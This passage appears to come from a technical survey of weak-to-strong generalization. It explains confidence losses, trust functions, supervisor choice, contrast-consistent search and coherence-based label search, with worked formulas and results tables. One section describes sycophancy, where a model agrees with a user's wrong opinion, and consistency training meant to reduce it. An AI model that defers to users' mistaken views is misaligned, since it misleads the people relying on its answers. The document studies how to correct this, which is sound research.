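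| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs of similar size | Passing labels through two models of intermediate size |
| Chatbot preferences | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

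Students almost always beat their supervisors. But the result was weakest on chatbot preferences, the task closest to how developers train assistants.

### The confidence loss

The confidence loss lets a student keep its own answer when it disagrees with the supervisor. For a task with two labels, let f be the student's probability for the positive label and w the supervisor's. The student's hard pseudo-label, f̂, is 1 if f is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The loss is

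L = (1 − α) · H(w, f) + α · H(f̂, f),

where H is the cross-entropy, with the target first. This equals the cross-entropy with a single mixed target, (1 − α)w + αf̂.

Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that half of each batch got a positive pseudo-label, because the classes were balanced. Over the first 20% of training, they raised α from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

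If the supervisor gives a probability of 0.2 and the student 0.9, the target with α = 0.75 is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80. Training on the weak label alone would pull the student toward 0.2 and reverse its answer.

The second term is the same as in Lee's pseudo-labeling, and α rises gradually in both methods. But Lee used pseudo-labels only for unlabeled examples and had correct labels for the others. Here each example has a weak label and a pseudo-label that may contradict each other, and neither is known to be correct. The loss reinforces the student's confident answers whether or not they are right, so it should help only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the weak label.

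The results fit this explanation. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, this loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Errors that a student can copy

Students copied some of their supervisors' errors. With ordinary fine-tuning, a student's rate of agreement with its supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is 70% accurate and its student agrees with it on 80% of examples, the student must repeat the supervisor's error on at least 10% of examples. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them.

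When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often peaked before it had seen all the training data once, then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. On the language datasets, using correct rather than weak labels to decide when to stop raised the share of the gap recovered by 10 percentage points, which is one measure of how much a trusted validation set helps.

Burns and colleagues also varied the type of error while keeping label accuracy the same. In one test, the supervisor was a linear classifier that used some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce its errors exactly. The student then improved little on its labels. When the errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

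Later theory supports some of these findings. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the strong model's error and calibration. It concludes that the weak model must be accurate and well calibrated, and that the strong model should not train too long on the weak model's labels.

### Learning when to trust a weak teacher

The share of the gap recovered can overstate the value of weak labels, because a strong model may do well without them. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, therefore compared each student with the same model before fine-tuning. In one case, the teacher answered 43.1% of general-knowledge questions correctly. The student scored 73.8% before fine-tuning, 74.7% after training on the teacher's answers, and 81.2% after training on correct answers. Training on the teacher's answers recovered 83% of the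 gap between the teacher's score and 81.2%, but only 12% of the gap between the student's original score and 81.2%.

One method trains a small network, called a trust function, to predict whether a teacher model's answer is right. The network takes the teacher's internal activations as input and learns from questions with known answers. It then scores the teacher's answers to new questions, and the student model trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

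The table compares ways to select the same number of weak labels. OLMo2 and Qwen3 are families of open language models. The teachers were smaller models from the same family as the student.

| Student's accuracy | Knowledge, OLMo2-13B | Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | Chess, Qwen3-14B | Chess, OLMo2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.7% | 26.0% | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Teacher most confident | 75.1% | 25.6% | 37.5% | 40.7% |
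| Trust function | 80.9% | 26.6% | 44.1% | 41.5% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 27.4% | 39.9% | 54.5% |

On the knowledge questions, selecting answers on which two teachers agreed gave 76.7%, also well below the trust function.

In one chess test, a student trained with the trust function did better than one trained on correct labels, but mainly because the function selected more useful puzzles. Replacing the teacher's moves on those puzzles with the official solutions changed the student's accuracy only from 44.1% to 43.6%.

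Trust functions need correct labels, though not always from the target dataset. For knowledge and mathematics, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained them on one dataset and used them on another with the same question format. For chess, the labels came from the same collection of puzzles. The method worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess, so it is uncertain whether a trust function trained on tasks people can check would work on tasks they cannot.

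### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors the student can reproduce. The most accurate supervisor is therefore not always the best one to learn from, because the student may reproduce its small errors in full, while a less accurate supervisor's larger errors do no harm if the student filters them out.

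They also give an example in which unlabeled data cannot reveal how useful a supervisor is. Each input has three features, u, z and v, which are independently +1 or −1, and the student can use only u and z. Supervisor 1 predicts 2u + z + v and supervisor 2 predicts −2u + z − v. The correct answer is either u/2 + v (case A) or −u/2 − v (case B). The mean squared errors are:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
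| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

In case A, supervisor 1's student is worse than supervisor 1, while in case B it is better. The best mixture gives supervisor 1 a weight of 5/8 in case A and 3/8 in case B. But the inputs and the supervisors' predictions are identical in both cases, so we cannot tell the cases apart even with unlimited unlabeled data. Disagreements between the supervisors show how their errors differ, but we cannot use them to find errors that both supervisors make.

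A modest number of correct labels can settle the choice. With n random labels, the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most

v₀² · d/n,

where v₀² bounds the average squared size of the labels, and d is at most the number of supervisors minus one. With five supervisors and v₀² = 1, 400 labels limit the extra error to 0.01. Known facts about how the supervisors learned can reduce d further.

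The theory covers squared error and students that learn linearly from their labels, and Li and Cai tested it only on synthetic data. They also warn that a random sample of labels may miss rare kinds of input.

### Consistency between a statement and its opposite

Contrast-consistent search looks for a representation of truth inside a language model without using labels or changing the model's weights. As *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) describes it, the method turns each question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". A classifier uses the model's internal activations to give each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimizes

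(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second prevents the classifier from always answering 0.5. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Swapping the probabilities of the two statements in each pair gives the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which statement is true. As in co-training, a few labels can settle this. Other properties that reverse between the two statements are harder to rule out. If every question includes Alice's opinion, exactly one statement in each pair agrees with her. A classifier that detects agreement with Alice can have a loss of zero without representing truth.

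*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method first removes the most prominent difference between the statements, their wording. The next most prominent difference is not necessarily the knowledge researchers want to find.

### Consistency across a whole set of labels

Majority-vote training compares several answers to one question, while internal coherence maximization compares labels across many questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. They maximize

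U = α · Σ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled examples) − (number of contradictions),

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ and α sets the weight of predictability. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time.

Suppose there are two mathematics questions, each with one right and one wrong answer to label. With correct labels, the model might give each label a probability of 0.9 based on the other three, so the log probabilities sum to 4 ln 0.9 = −0.42. Labeling all four answers "true" might raise each probability to 0.95 and the sum to −0.21. But two different answers to one question cannot both be true, so this labeling contains two contradictions. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so with α = 1 the score is −0.21 − 4 = −4.21, which is lower than the correct labels' score of −0.42.

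Models fine-tuned on the resulting labels judged mathematical solutions and factual claims as well as models fine-tuned on correct labels did. They were better at choosing the more helpful and harmless chatbot answer than models trained on labels from individual people.

The contradiction rule alone cannot determine which of two answers is better, because reversing every preference creates no contradictions. The pretrained model's concept of "helpful" has to settle which answer is preferred. Wen and colleagues tested this by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, because the task description did not indicate that preference.

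*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that such methods favor behavior that is jointly probable under the pretrained model. It calls the full training process semi-supervised, although the search for coherent labels uses no supervision.

### Consistency with and without a user's opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Consistency training can address it by using the model's answer to a plain question as the training target for the same question with the user's opinion added. This is like using the model's prediction on a weakly augmented image as the label for a strongly augmented version of that image.

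Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, but only 50 when each question includes a wrong opinion. If training makes the model give the same answers with the opinion as it gave without it, accuracy returns to 80. The other 20 answers stay wrong because the training does not check whether the original answers were correct. A popular misconception that the model repeats even when the question includes no opinion would also remain.

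The added text must not contain evidence about the answer. "I think the bridge is 40 meters long" may be a guess, but "I measured the bridge, and it is 40 meters long" should affect the answer. Training a model to ignore both could make it less accurate.

### How the earlier lessons carry over

| Lesson | Original condition | Counterpart here | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient views | Each view determines the label | The pretrained model already represents the concept | Holds for mathematical correctness, fails for the sun poems |
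| Differing errors | One learner's errors look random to the other | The student cannot easily reproduce the supervisor's errors | Large gains with random errors, little gain when the student could copy them |
| Label-preserving changes | An altered copy has the same label | Rephrasing a question or adding an opinion | Burns and colleagues found no improvement from consistency across rephrasings on some language datasets |
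| Selection by confidence | Confident predictions are usually right | Using the supervisor's most confident labels | Helped with labels about 60% accurate, but not at 70–80% |
| A few trusted labels | They represent the whole task | Correct labels for easier or related tasks | Trust functions worked across datasets with the same format, and less well across formats |

The evidence on rephrasing and confidence comes from preliminary experiments that were not fully tuned. Averaging the student's weights, as in Mean Teacher, did not help in those experiments either. The guarantees also apply here only in part, because the disagreement bound fails if a student copies its supervisor's errors, and expansion bounds require the student to treat neighboring examples alike.

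Trusted labels are most likely to be available for easy examples, but training on these may not improve performance on hard ones. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, average accuracy improved, but accuracy on hard puzzles stayed about the same or fell slightly.

### Tests with known answers

Weak labels may be enough if a pretrained model already has the required knowledge, because they then need only indicate which task to perform. In one test by Wen and colleagues, people asked which of two blog posts had a male author were right about 60% of the time. Internal coherence maximization, which uses no labels, reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels.

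Wen and colleagues also used their method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. It received about the same average score from another model's scoring system as a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

The main objection is that researchers could check the answers in these tests, and without known answers they could not have told which methods worked. People could not reliably infer the bloggers' gender from their writing, but the bloggers had reported it. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, although they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets for later tests.

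The tasks may also be unusually easy to learn from weak labels. Pretraining text contains many human explanations and answers, including some for similar questions, whereas knowledge beyond human ability may be harder to bring out. To reduce this problem, Burns and colleagues tested image models pretrained without labels. A student trained on labels from a supervisor with 56.6% accuracy reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels. It still recovered 41.5% of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and 74.9%, but the researchers knew the correct answers here too.

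Future models may also be better at copying their supervisors' errors. Pretraining on human text teaches models to predict what people write, but it had not taught the students in these experiments to imitate the small language models that supervised them. Burns and colleagues suggest testing whether the results hold with human supervisors, for example by having third graders label data for today's strongest models.
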